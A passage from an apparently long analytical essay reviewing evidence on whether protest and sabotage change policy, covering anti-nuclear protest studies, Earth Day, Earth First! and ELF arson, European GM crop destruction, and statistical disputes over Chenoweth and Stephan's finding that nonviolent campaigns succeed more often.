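In *Useless Protest?* (2007), the political scientist Marco Giugni checked whether years with more anti-nuclear protest in the United States preceded changes in nuclear policy. He counted American protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995, and measured policy by the number of construction permits and by nuclear power's share of electricity production.

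Protest alone had no statistically significant effect on either permits or growth in nuclear output. Protest combined with public opposition was modestly associated with lower growth in output, but this result rested on only 16 years of data and would not pass the usual 5% test of significance. The analysis did not control for other causes, and it found, oddly, that greater public opposition preceded an increase in permits.

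A bigger problem is that Giugni measured policy by the one-year change in nuclear output. Reactors take many years to build, so output can keep rising long after companies stop ordering new ones. Giugni writes that the American nuclear industry nearly collapsed after Three Mile Island, but his measure would largely miss this. He also counted peaceful and violent protests together, so his results cannot show which worked better.

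Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed data on Italy, Switzerland and the United States using a different method. They identified periods of high and low protest, then recorded whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement had strong allies in parliament and whether policy later changed. For nuclear power, they allowed five years for policy to change.

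Policy changed after only two of the eight nuclear periods. In Italy, protest surged after Chernobyl, and a 1987 referendum led to a moratorium. In Switzerland, protest had already faded by the late 1980s, but the public was hostile to nuclear power and the movement had allies in parliament. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990.

Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest never changed policy without help from public opinion or political allies. The Italian case fits this conclusion, but their data do not fully support the broader theory that protest works best when it has both. Switzerland and the United States had strong protest, favourable opinion and allies in the late 1970s, yet the study records no policy change in either country. Public opinion in both was only just above the study's 51% threshold for favourable, at 52% and 55%, compared with 74% in Italy after Chernobyl.

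## Environmental sabotage, from forests to genetically modified crops, 1970 to 2006

Opposition to nuclear power was part of a larger environmental movement, whose best-known early event was peaceful. On 22 April 1970, between 20 and 25 million Americans, roughly one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. They marched, planted trees, cleared litter or attended lectures, and about 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools joined in. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who had proposed the day, wanted to force the environment into national politics. Sabotage became common only later, so Earth Day is a useful benchmark for judging what sabotage added.

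### Earth Day and the weather

On the first Earth Day, the United States had no Environmental Protection Agency and no Clean Water Act, according to Notre Dame Magazine. That December, President Nixon set up the agency and signed a much stronger Clean Air Act. The Clean Water Act followed in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Earth Day probably hastened these laws by showing politicians how many people cared, but Congress had already begun passing environmental laws. A large oil spill off California had shocked the public in 1969, and Nixon had signed the National Environmental Policy Act almost four months before Earth Day.

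The economists Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy looked for local effects instead. A place like Boulder, Colorado, probably had a big celebration but might have been greener in later years anyway, as Hungerman explained in an interview with the American Economic Association. So Hungerman and Moorthy (2021), in *Every Day is Earth Day*, used rain as a natural experiment. In simplified form, they estimated:

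y(c, t) = φ × r(c) + controls + region + year + error

Here y(c, t) is an outcome in community c in year t, such as the level of air pollution. r(c) is the rainfall there on 22 April 1970, minus the average for that date between 1968 and 1990. The coefficient φ is the change in the outcome associated with each extra unit of rain. Few places celebrated Earth Day again until 1990, so later celebrations could not confound the results for the 1970s and 1980s.

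Places with more rain on Earth Day in 1970 showed weaker support for environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, mainly among people who had been under 20 in 1970. For them, an extra four millimetres of rain, a fairly typical difference between places, lowered support about as much as being four years older. Places with more rain that day also had slightly more carbon monoxide in the air. This difference became detectable only about five years later, perhaps because the students Earth Day had influenced were by then old enough to drive. In the 1980s, more babies in these places were born with congenital abnormalities.

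Rain on other days in April 1970 generally had no such relationship with later outcomes. Hungerman and Moorthy repeated the test with rain on other April days from 1968 to 1990, and the results for opinion and birth defects were still unusual by comparison. But they found no effect on low birthweight, and the carbon monoxide result was only marginally significant in this check.

The size of the estimated effect on birth defects is hard to believe. An extra four millimetres of rain would have raised the share of babies with a recorded abnormality by about a tenth. In a survey of young adults, the same amount of rain reduced the share who remembered joining a protest in 1970 by just under one percentage point. The survey would have missed many people who only picked up litter or attended a lecture, and rain may have spoiled events without keeping people away. Still, the drop in turnout seems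 too small to explain such a large change in newborns' health. The effect on opinion is more plausible, because a memorable day at school could easily shape a teenager's views.

The study supports the idea that a peaceful event can have local benefits that nobody notices for years. It cannot measure Earth Day's influence on national laws, because those laws applied to every place, whether or not it rained there on Earth Day.

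### Did violence end the wave of the 1970s?

Gaensbauer blames violence, and the loss of public support that followed, for ending the environmental wave of the 1970s. The best test of the timing comes from the criminologists Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012). Their *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* combines twelve sources into a list of 1,069 illegal incidents in the United States from 1970 to 2007. The table shows these counts alongside some of the main federal laws and rules.

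| Period | Federal laws and rules | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–74 | Clean Air, Clean Water, Endangered Species and Safe Drinking Water Acts | Rare |
| 1975–80 | Laws on toxic substances and hazardous waste, the Superfund clean-up law, protection of Alaskan wilderness | Rare |
| 1981–89 | Stronger Superfund and Clean Water laws, ratification of the ozone treaty | Rising to 39 in 1989 |
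| 1990–2001 | Stronger Clean Air Act, protection of the California desert, the Roadless Rule for national forests | Rising to a peak of 159 in 2001 |
| 2002–07 | Few | Down 79% from the peak by 2007 |

American environmentalists were still winning major laws in December 1980, a decade after the first Earth Day, and sabotage had been rare throughout that decade. The oil shocks, high inflation and the election of Ronald Reagan are more obvious causes of the legislative slowdown that followed than sabotage is. Public support did not collapse. In the surveys that Hungerman and Moorthy used, 62% of respondents between 1977 and 1993 said the country was spending too little on the environment.

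Only two of the twelve sources cover years before 1980, so the count of incidents in the 1970s is too low. But Carson and colleagues expect that most of the missing incidents were minor, and an attack serious enough to turn the nation against environmentalism would probably have been recorded.

Gaensbauer's account fits the French anti-nuclear movement better, since that movement lost much of its support after the clashes at Creys-Malville in 1977. In the United States, by contrast, activists turned to sabotage after losing a fight over wilderness in the late 1970s, when the Forest Service declined to protect many of the areas conservationists cared about most.

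### Earth First! and tree spiking

That defeat led a few activists to found Earth First! in 1980. Its best-known founder, Dave Foreman, had worked for the Wilderness Society, a mainstream conservation group. *Radical Environmentalism's Print History* (Taylor, 2018) explains that the founders thought corporate money had corrupted democratic politics and that nature had value regardless of its use to people. They believed this justified breaking the law to defend nature. Edward Abbey's 1975 novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, about saboteurs in the American desert, also inspired them.

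By the mid-1980s the movement's members were blockading bulldozers, occupying old trees and sometimes damaging logging equipment. Their most controversial tactic was tree spiking, which makes trees dangerous to cut and mill. On 8 May 1987 a spiked log severely injured George Alexander, a sawmill worker in Cloverdale, California. Nobody proved that Earth First! was responsible, but Edge Effects' *Earth First! and the Ethics of American Environmentalism* reports that the association alone caused a public backlash and a dispute among activists. In 1988 Congress made tree spiking a federal crime. Because tree spiking recklessly risks lives, it should be classed as violence against people.

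In the spring of 1990, activists in northern California publicly renounced tree spiking. Judi Bari, who led the effort, wanted an alliance with loggers and mill workers, which was hardly possible while they feared for their lives. The renunciation did not bind activists elsewhere. Most of the tree spiking in the data Carson and colleagues collected happened after Alexander's injury.

On 24 May 1990, weeks after the renunciation, a bomb exploded in Bari's car in Oakland, nearly killing her and injuring her fellow organiser Darryl Cherney. Police arrested them both and accused them of knowingly carrying the bomb. Nobody was ever convicted of planting it. In 2002, five years after Bari died of cancer, a jury found that FBI agents and Oakland police had violated the pair's rights, and awarded $4.4 million.

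Earth First! split, partly because of the bombing and the arrest of Foreman and others in 1989. Foreman left to promote wilderness protection through conservation biology, while many of those who stayed were anarchists with broader aims. Even so, most of the movement's campaigns in the 1990s used protests, lawsuits and disruptive nonviolent action. In 1996 thousands of people gathered in northern California to oppose logging in ancient redwood groves, and police arrested more than a thousand. Three years later the federal and state governments bought the most valuable groves from the logging company. In Arizona, environmentalists and Native Americans failed to stop three telescopes on Mount Graham, but Taylor credits them with preventing eight more.

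These results do not prove that giving up tree spiking helped, because the redwood campaign also had help from courts enforcing the Endangered Species Act, and the logging company was deep in debt. But the campaign drew thousands of people to a remote area, and many of them might have stayed away from a movement known for injuring workers.

### The Earth Liberation Front

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) began in Britain in 1976. In 1992, British members of Earth First! who were frustrated by its commitment to nonviolence founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF). Neither group had leaders or a membership list. Small cells acted on their own and claimed their attacks in the group's name. According to Prospect, the ELF's rules told members to cause as much economic damage as possible but to "take all necessary precautions against harming life".

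The ELF became nationally known in October 1998, when its members set fire to a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, that was expanding into the habitat of threatened lynx. According to Beck's *On the Radical Cusp*, radicalism among environmentalists had seemed to be declining until then. The fire caused about $12 million in damage and hurt nobody. The resort rebuilt, and the expansion opened little more than a year later.

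The two groups committed 239 arsons and bombings in the United States between 1995 and 2010, according to *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013). About 23% of the targets were private homes, many of them new developments, and 14% were car dealerships. Timber and logging companies made up less than 5%, although the ELF had grown out of a movement to save forests. The costliest fire destroyed an unfinished block of flats in San Diego in August 2003 and caused an estimated $50 million in losses.

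Carson and colleagues put the total damage from the incidents they studied at more than $194 million. This total leaves out most of the incidents that caused damage, because the sources gave no dollar amount for them, though those incidents were probably smaller. Animal rights activists committed 600 of the incidents and environmentalists committed 391. A total for "ecoterrorism" can therefore mislead readers about the environmental movement.

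Only ten of the 1,069 incidents injured anyone. In the one fatal incident, a veterinary dean was shot in Tennessee in February 1990, but the authorities never established that an animal rights group was responsible. The count evidently excludes Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured many more between 1978 and 1995. The exclusion is reasonable because he acted alone and opposed industrial technology as a whole, but he did read a radical environmental newspaper and chose one of his victims from its list of enemies. Most activists rejected his violence, although a few wrote in his defence.

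The fires did a lot of damage but changed little policy. The radicals won their clearest concession in a separate animal rights campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Activists harassed and threatened people and damaged property, and one of the company's main financial backers sold its shares. But the company stayed in business, and a court convicted six of the campaign's leading American members.

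### Prosecution and decline

In *No Option But Sabotage* (2026), the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff asks why sabotage became rarer in the United States just as climate change became more alarming. He interviewed more than 110 people and compiled 1,331 direct actions from 1995 to 2022, from tree occupations to arson. He attributes the decline mainly to repression. In a review of the book, Zhang (2026) is persuaded that activists did not simply turn to nonviolence for strategic or moral reasons. Informers, surveillance and long sentences damaged the trust that leaderless groups relied on, which Zhang considers a more lasting effect than the arrests.

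The FBI made the first major arrests of Operation Backfire, its main operation against the ELF, in December 2005. About two-thirds of those arrested cooperated and named others. Chermak and colleagues found that people convicted across all ELF and ALF arsons and bombings received prison sentences averaging 86 months, or just over seven years.

The total number of incidents had been falling since 2001, four years before the arrests, but arsons and bombings peaked at 28 in 2003 and dropped sharply only in 2006. The arrests therefore explain the end of the arson better than the earlier fall in vandalism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many activists may have feared being treated as terrorists. They also had reason to fear long sentences. In June 2001 an Oregon judge had given an activist more than 22 years for a fire that damaged three vehicles, though an appeal later led to a shorter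 term.

All these counts depend on what people recorded. Carson and colleagues drew partly on lists kept by the fur industry and by supporters of animal research, who had reason to exaggerate the threat. *Historical Spatio-Temporal Data on North American Radical Environmental Direct-Action Events* (Almquist, Bagozzi and Blinova, 2025) used reports from activists and their allies, who also had reason to exaggerate how much they had done. Zeitzoff accepts that his data probably undercount actions. Activists who feared prison may also have stopped claiming small attacks, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

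Repression stopped the arson, but that does not show the arson was ineffective, because a tactic can win concessions and still become too dangerous to use. Judging the ELF and the wider movement requires looking at their effect on policy.

### The Roadless Rule

The movement's strongest claim to a national victory is the Roadless Area Conservation Rule, which the Clinton administration issued in January 2001. The rule was meant to stop most road building and logging on about 58 million acres of national forest, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Taylor calls it inconceivable that the government would have issued the rule without a decade of disruptive resistance to logging. According to Edge Effects, the historian Keith Woodhouse also considers it one of the most far-reaching legacies of Earth First!'s style of wilderness advocacy.

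Disruption probably helped. Blockades made logging on public land expensive and controversial, and they kept some forests standing during legal disputes. But "inconceivable" is too strong. The Forest Service already had more roads than it could afford to maintain, with a repair backlog of several billion dollars. Courts had sharply reduced logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl. Mainstream groups ran a large campaign for the rule, and the government held about 600 public meetings and received more than a million comments, most of them favourable. The president, in his last weeks in office, also had little to fear from the timber industry.

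Taylor's argument is also about disruption in general, so it does little to support arson. The blockades began well before the ELF's first major American fires and involved far more people. It is unclear how burning houses or car dealerships would have made officials more willing to protect forests.

Arson may instead have cost environmentalists votes. Farrer and Klein (2019), in *How Radical Environmental Sabotage Impacts US Elections*, studied congressional districts where the Green Party had won some votes at the previous election, and compared those that had since had a serious attack with those that had not. Their estimate of the effect on the Green vote, in percentage points, works out as:

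Effect = −4.3 + 0.049 × F

If none of the Greens' candidates for state office had lost over the previous five years, an attack lowers the Green vote by 4.3 points. If all of them had lost, an attack raises it by 0.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Farrer and Klein conclude that voters are more forgiving of sabotage when peaceful politics has been tried and failed.

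This is weak evidence. The main analysis has only 85 observations, and no Green candidate among them won more than 4.11% of the vote, so an average loss of 4.3 points is impossible. F is also zero in states where no Green ran for state office. Greens rarely won such races, so most of the zeros probably come from these states. If so, the study mainly compares states with and without an active Green Party, and provides little evidence about places where the party had been winning. Farrer and Klein found no clear effect on the Democratic or Republican vote. That result matters more for policy because those parties write the laws.

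Overall, the Roadless Rule is evidence for using disruptive nonviolent action as part of a campaign that, as in this case, also has lawyers, lobbyists and a sympathetic president. The rule survived a decade of lawsuits, but in June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it planned to rescind the rule.

### Crop destruction in Europe

Europeans who destroyed genetically modified (GM) crops seem to have had better results. Companies began selling GM maize and soya in Europe in 1996. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM products, and it did not resume until 2004.

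| Date | Event | Type of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1996 | Britain links a fatal brain disease to beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease" | Food scare |
| Early 1997 | Austria and Luxembourg ban a GM maize that the EU had approved | Government action |
| April 1997 | About 1.2 million Austrians sign a petition against GM food and crops | Lawful protest |
| January 1998 | French farmers destroy a store of GM maize seed | Property destruction |
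| March 1998 | Iceland, a British supermarket chain, says it will drop GM ingredients | Consumer pressure |
| October 1998 | The EU gives its last approval before the halt | |
| March–April 1999 | Larger British supermarkets follow Iceland | Consumer pressure |
| June 1999 | Five governments say they will block new approvals | Government action |
| July 1999 | Greenpeace activists destroy part of a GM maize trial in Norfolk, England | Property destruction |
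| May 2004 | Approvals resume | |

Unlike the ELF, many people who destroyed crops acted openly and waited to be arrested. José Bové, a leader of the French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne, took part in the attack on the maize seed in January 1998 and received a suspended sentence. In June 1999 he and other activists destroyed GM rice plants at a public research institute in Montpellier. He spent about six weeks in prison in 2003 for destroying GM plants.

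Some juries and judges acquitted activists. The 28 Greenpeace activists in the Norfolk case, including its British director, Lord Melchett, argued that they had acted to protect neighbouring crops from GM pollen. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage in September 2000, after an earlier jury had failed to agree. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows how many approved of the action and how many only accepted the legal defence. In December 2005 a court in Orléans acquitted 49 people who had destroyed GM maize, ruling that they had acted out of necessity, but an appeal court overturned that decision six months later.

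A public court trial gave a platform to activists who destroyed genetically modified crops, and acting openly made them harder to portray as terrorists. American arsonists differed sharply from them in this respect, but crops in a field are also worth much less than a ski resort, and destroying them puts fewer lives at risk. The activists also damaged public research, including field trials meant to find out whether the crops harmed wildlife.

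### What stopped the approvals

The timing of crop destruction limits how much it can explain the halt in approvals. Activists had wrecked some trial plots in 1997 and 1998, but the best-known attacks and all the acquittals described above came after the last approval, so they may have helped prolong the halt but could not have started it. Destruction probably discouraged research. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters in the few years after 1998, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

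The case that consumer pressure mattered is stronger, especially in Britain. In early 1999 newspapers heavily covered a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats, which the Royal Society later judged unsupported. Within weeks Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and large manufacturers soon did the same. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's food, so activists needed to persuade only a few companies. GM ingredients also offered shoppers no visible benefit, which made them easy to give up. But governments controlled approvals of GM crops, and the British government still supported the technology.

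The food scares made official reassurances less believable. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. A scandal over dioxins in Belgian food broke out just before the five governments announced their block in June 1999. However, the scares do not explain the differences between countries. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its government did not join the block. Austria was among the most hostile to GM crops and did not find its first case of BSE until 2001.

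National politics helps fill this gap. New approvals needed broad support among member states, so a group of determined governments could delay them. By the end of 1998, Green parties were in the governing coalitions of France and Germany. Charlie Harrison, who studied the case as a possible precedent for protests against advanced AI, stresses the importance of these allies. He also credits organisations that had campaigned since the 1980s and so were ready to exploit the events of 1997 and 1998.

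Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt on approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points, for example from 40% to between 70% and 90%. The figure is a personal judgement, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests. An earlier version assumed that the halt was certain once the protests took place, and Harrison revised it after a reader pointed out that this would exaggerate their influence. The estimate covers every kind of protest, so it does not isolate the effect of crop destruction.

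Approvals of genetically modified crops most likely stopped because food scares made the public receptive to objections, lawful campaigning and consumer pressure turned public concern into a political problem, and sympathetic governments blocked new crops. Crop destruction brought publicity, but approvals would probably have stopped without it.

### Why the United States was different

American activists also destroyed GM crops, and the ELF attacked research facilities. On 31 December 1999 its members set fire to a university office in Michigan because of the office's work on GM crops, causing about $1 million in damage. In May 2001 arsonists caused more than $5 million in damage to a University of Washington centre that they believed was genetically modifying trees. Neither attack slowed the spread of GM crops. GM varieties made up about half of the American soya crop in 2000 and nearly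 nine-tenths in 2005. By Harrison's figures, the United States now grows more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe.

American opponents had fewer ways to obstruct the technology. Federal agencies approved GM crops under existing laws, and no group of state governments could block them. The government did not require labels, so shoppers who disliked GM ingredients could not easily avoid them. Most Americans also had no recent experience comparable to BSE.

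The opponents' few successes in the United States came through buyers. Monsanto stopped selling GM potatoes in 2001, after McDonald's and other large customers had rejected them. In 2004 it shelved its GM wheat, largely because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. European consumers may therefore have done more than American saboteurs to restrain GM crops in the United States.

Even the European victory was limited. The EU kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed during the halt, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Scientific reviews have generally found the approved foods no riskier than conventional ones, so the halt may have prevented little harm. For people trying to contain a dangerous technology, a more serious problem is that farmers in North and South America planted GM crops on a vast scale while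 Europe refused them.

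## Worldwide comparisons of violent and nonviolent campaigns, 2006 to 2026

The movements covered so far arose in a few countries, most of them democracies, and each had its own mix of causes. Political scientists have tried to overcome these limits by counting campaigns worldwide, much as Gamson counted American protest groups. In the best-known count, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan reported that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. The book became the standard reference for people who favour nonviolence, and researchers were still disputing it in 2026.

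### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

Their dataset, NAVCO, covers 323 campaigns, 106 of them mainly nonviolent and 217 mainly violent. Almost all were maximalist, and the violent ones were mostly armed insurgencies. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak and its actions visibly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

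These rules affect the result, since a campaign that won half of what it wanted counts as a failure. The time limit may also favour nonviolent campaigns, because they seem to win sooner when they do win. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026) reports this finding from a study led by Ilker Kalin.

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the gap mainly by the number of people who take part. Joining an insurgency requires fitness, secrecy and a willingness to kill, whereas almost anyone can stay home from work or join a march. A large and varied crowd can disrupt more of the economy and is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers sent to stop it. In the Philippines in February 1986, huge crowds surrounded mutinous troops in Manila, soldiers loyal to President Ferdinand Marcos would not fire on the crowds, and Marcos fled within days.

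In the data, nonviolent campaigns had on average about four times as many participants as violent ones, and 20 of the 25 largest campaigns were nonviolent. However, Chenoweth and Stephan usually measured a nonviolent campaign by its biggest demonstration and a violent one by its maximum number of fighters. Counting only fighters leaves out people who fed or hid them, so the difference in popular support was probably smaller than the difference in recorded size.

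The book also challenged the belief that nonviolence works only against mild opponents. According to Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin's *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (2021), Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns were just as likely to succeed against repressive regimes. In Chenoweth and Stephan's own models, how democratic the government was made almost no difference to a campaign's chances, but violent repression of the campaign itself was associated with much lower odds of success, about a sixth as high in one of the fullest models.

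### The 3.5% rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the same data had failed once at least 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration. This rule built on an earlier suggestion by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who put the threshold at 5%.

The rule spread widely, especially in the United States, where 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* describes how organisers, journalists and comedians cited it during the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The protests drew about 5 million people in June 2025, perhaps 7 million that October and a claimed 8 million in March 2026. Even the largest of these figures is less than 2.5% of the population.

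Chenoweth has since found two exceptions, which the Center for American Progress lists as Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–2014. More than 6% of Bahrain's population joined the protests at their peak. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful protectors. British troops put down the revolt in Brunei, and Saudi forces entered Bahrain in March 2011. The Connector adds Hong Kong and Israel as places where sustained mass movements failed. Whether the Hong Kong movement failed depends on which of its demands is considered. Well over 3.5% of the city marched in June 2019, and the government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests, but it refused free elections.

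In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth calls the figure a description of past movements and a rule of thumb. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once organisers aim for it, and that it may not apply to reform movements.

There are statistical reasons for the same caution. Few campaigns have been so large, and a perfect record over a few cases proves little. If fifteen campaigns passed a threshold and all won, the true failure rate above it could still be nearly one in five. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people are more willing to protest once a government looks close to collapse. A movement that put all its effort into filling the streets for one day would be copying the size of past successful campaigns without whatever had made them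 succeed.

### Dworschak's replication

The 53% and 26% are raw rates. Nonviolent campaigns may have faced weaker governments or arisen in luckier decades, so Chenoweth and Stephan also estimated eight statistical models that adjust for such differences. In simplified form, each is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × N + controls

Here p is a campaign's probability of success, and N is 1 if the campaign was nonviolent and 0 if it was violent. If β is above zero, nonviolence is associated with higher odds of success. The controls vary by model and include how democratic the target government was, its population and military capabilities, whether it used violent repression, the campaign's goal, and how many people took part.

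In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), the political scientist Christoph Dworschak reran all eight models on the original data. The estimates matched the book's, apart from rounding, but the levels of statistical significance did not. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in fewer than 5% of cases.

| Model | Campaigns | Controls for participation? | Estimate of β | Standard error | Significant? |
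| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 141 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.49 | Only at 10% |
| 2 | 153 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 | No |
| 3 | 163 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 | No |
| 4 | 323 | No | 1.09 | 0.25 | At 1% |
| 5 | 323 | No | 1.26 | 0.26 | At 1% |
| 6 | 323 | No | 1.08 | 0.28 | At 1% |
| 7 | 134 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.53 | Only at 10% |
| 8 | 134 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.68 | No |

The book had marked models 2, 3 and 8 as highly significant, and a footnote explained that nonviolence and participation were jointly significant. But a joint test can be highly significant just because participation has a large effect, so it cannot establish that nonviolence has an effect of its own.

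All the strong results come from the models that leave out participation. The models that include it also use only about half the campaigns or fewer, because information on the rest is incomplete, and none of them gives a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Dworschak focused on model 7, which has the most controls of any model that was still significant at all. Its estimate of 0.96 means nonviolence multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from 0.93, a slight disadvantage, to 7.4, a large advantage.

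### How many missing failures would it take?

Peaceful movements that fizzle out often go unrecorded, so Dworschak then asked what would happen if the data had missed some nonviolent failures. He compares the problem to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Chenoweth and Stephan's sources make the problem worse. They took many violent campaigns from systematic databases of wars, but for nonviolent ones they relied mainly on three works that did not aim to be complete. One covered transitions from autocracy to democracy, which are mostly successes, and another was a bibliography of English-language material held in British libraries. About a dozen experts then helped check the list.

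The sample behind model 7 contains 50 nonviolent campaigns, of which 29 succeeded (58%), and 84 violent ones, of which 23 succeeded (27%). To bring the nonviolent rate down to the violent one, the number of nonviolent campaigns would have to rise until 29 successes made up 27.4% of them:

29 / (50 + x) = 23 / 84, so x ≈ 56

The data would therefore have to be missing no nonviolent successes and 56 nonviolent failures, which is more than the 50 nonviolent campaigns they contain. The same calculation for all 323 campaigns gives roughly 110 missing failures. Chenoweth and Stephan had run a similar check in the book, counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not have the higher success rate.

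Far fewer added failures are enough to make the result statistically insignificant. To simulate missing campaigns, Dworschak took 28 real nonviolent failures that model 7 had dropped for lack of data and filled the gaps in their records with plausible values. He added up to five at a time and repeated each test 10,000 times. With one extra failure, the result was no longer significant in most simulations, even at the 10% level. The table combines his results with two calculations from the raw rates: the 56 failures above and a standard test of whether the two rates differ.

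| Added nonviolent failures | Nonviolent success rate | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58% | |
| 1 | 57% | Model 7 usually loses significance |
| 8 | 50% | Model 8 without the participation control usually loses significance |
| 18 | 43% | Model 7 without the participation control usually loses significance |
| 19 | 42% | The difference in raw rates loses significance at the 5% level |
| 56 | 27% | The difference in raw rates disappears |

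One failure can have this effect because model 7's result was barely significant. Its estimate is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and significance at the 10% level requires about 1.64. If an extra failure lowered the estimate from 0.96 to 0.85 without changing the standard error, the result would no longer be significant, but the best guess would still be that nonviolence more than doubled the odds. Losing significance means only that the data no longer rule out an effect of zero, and showing that the effect is zero would take far more evidence.

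In another test, Dworschak drew 10,000 new samples of 134 campaigns from the original 134, allowing repeats. Nonviolence had a positive estimated effect in 93% of these samples, but the effect was significant at the 5% level in only 16%.

The stress test is also one-sided by design. Model 7 had dropped roughly as many nonviolent successes as nonviolent failures, but Dworschak added back only failures. That makes sense if historians overlook failures, but the test then shows only how fragile the result is, not how wrong it is.

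### The trouble with controlling for participation

Whether one missing campaign matters or it takes eighteen depends on whether the model controls for participation, and both choices have problems. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works largely because it attracts more people. Model 7 compares nonviolent and violent campaigns of the same size, so it removes much of the benefit they claim. Doctors would make a similar mistake if they tested a blood pressure drug by comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure. The drug would appear to prevent few strokes because the comparison left out its effect on blood pressure.

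Without the control for size, the estimate in model 7 rises from 0.96 to 1.62, which means that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about five. But leaving the control out creates the opposite problem, because size can also affect the choice of tactics. A cause that already has millions of supporters can stay peaceful and is likely to win anyway, while a small and desperate group may see no use in holding a march. The estimate for nonviolence would then include the effect of popularity that nonviolence did not create.

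Nobody has measured how popular each cause was before its supporters chose their tactics. Dworschak therefore tested how the result would change if some unmeasured factor were as closely tied to tactics and success as the campaign's goals are. Such a factor would make the result statistically insignificant in models 7 and 8, though only barely in model 7. He concluded that the book lacks robust statistical evidence that nonviolence is more effective, but added that this does not mean violence is more effective.

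The radical magazine Convergence draws a more practical lesson from the same data, that nonviolent movements have an advantage because they can grow. If so, there is little reason to expect a nonviolent campaign that stays small to match the well-known success rate.

### The search for missing campaigns

In *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2015), the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing cases in South America. Dworschak reports that Lehoucq found 13 campaigns that seemed to meet the book's criteria. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that first versions of datasets often miss cases, but that Lehoucq might have applied different criteria.

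Adding Lehoucq's eleven nonviolent campaigns to the full dataset would lower the nonviolent success rate from 53% to about 51%. If each of five other regions had eleven missing campaigns with the same record, the rate would be about 44%. Omissions on that scale would seriously weaken the claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed twice as often as violent ones, but nonviolent campaigns would still have the higher success rate.

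*Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022), by another group of researchers, puts the success rate of nonviolent mass campaigns since the early twentieth century even lower, at under 40%. About a third of the campaigns used dilemma actions, which are acts of civil disobedience that leave the authorities with no good response. The lower rate fits Dworschak's suspicion that failed campaigns are missing from earlier data, though the newer data also include more of the recent years, when campaigns have done badly.

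Alexei Anisin, another critic, argued in 2020 that the data omit successful violent revolutions as well as failed nonviolent ones. Both omissions would exaggerate the advantage of nonviolence. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin replied in 2021, and Anisin responded the same year. They disagreed partly over how to classify a campaign that uses several methods, a question that better records alone cannot settle.

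Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book had misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that modest changes to the models undid other results. They also criticised its instrumental variable analysis, which uses the same logic as the rainfall studies. According to Dworschak, the variables the book used in place of rain included how democratic and how powerful the target government was, either of which could easily affect a campaign's success directly.

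Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. That August they defended their conclusion in a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

The critics have made a better case that the finding is uncertain than that its direction is wrong. Crabtree and Holbein write that their results are not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Lehoucq's cases and Dworschak's simulations narrow the gap without reversing it. The claim that nonviolence is "twice as effective" is too precise, and it does not describe what would happen if a given movement changed its tactics.

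The average also hides differences between movements. Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, whose 2022 study Borbáth and Dollbaum later re-examined, found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when they come from excluded ethnic groups. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) confirms that campaigns made up only of excluded groups do worse than those of privileged groups. But such minorities have still done better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones, and that comparison matters more to a minority choosing its tactics.

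### Riots and armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns

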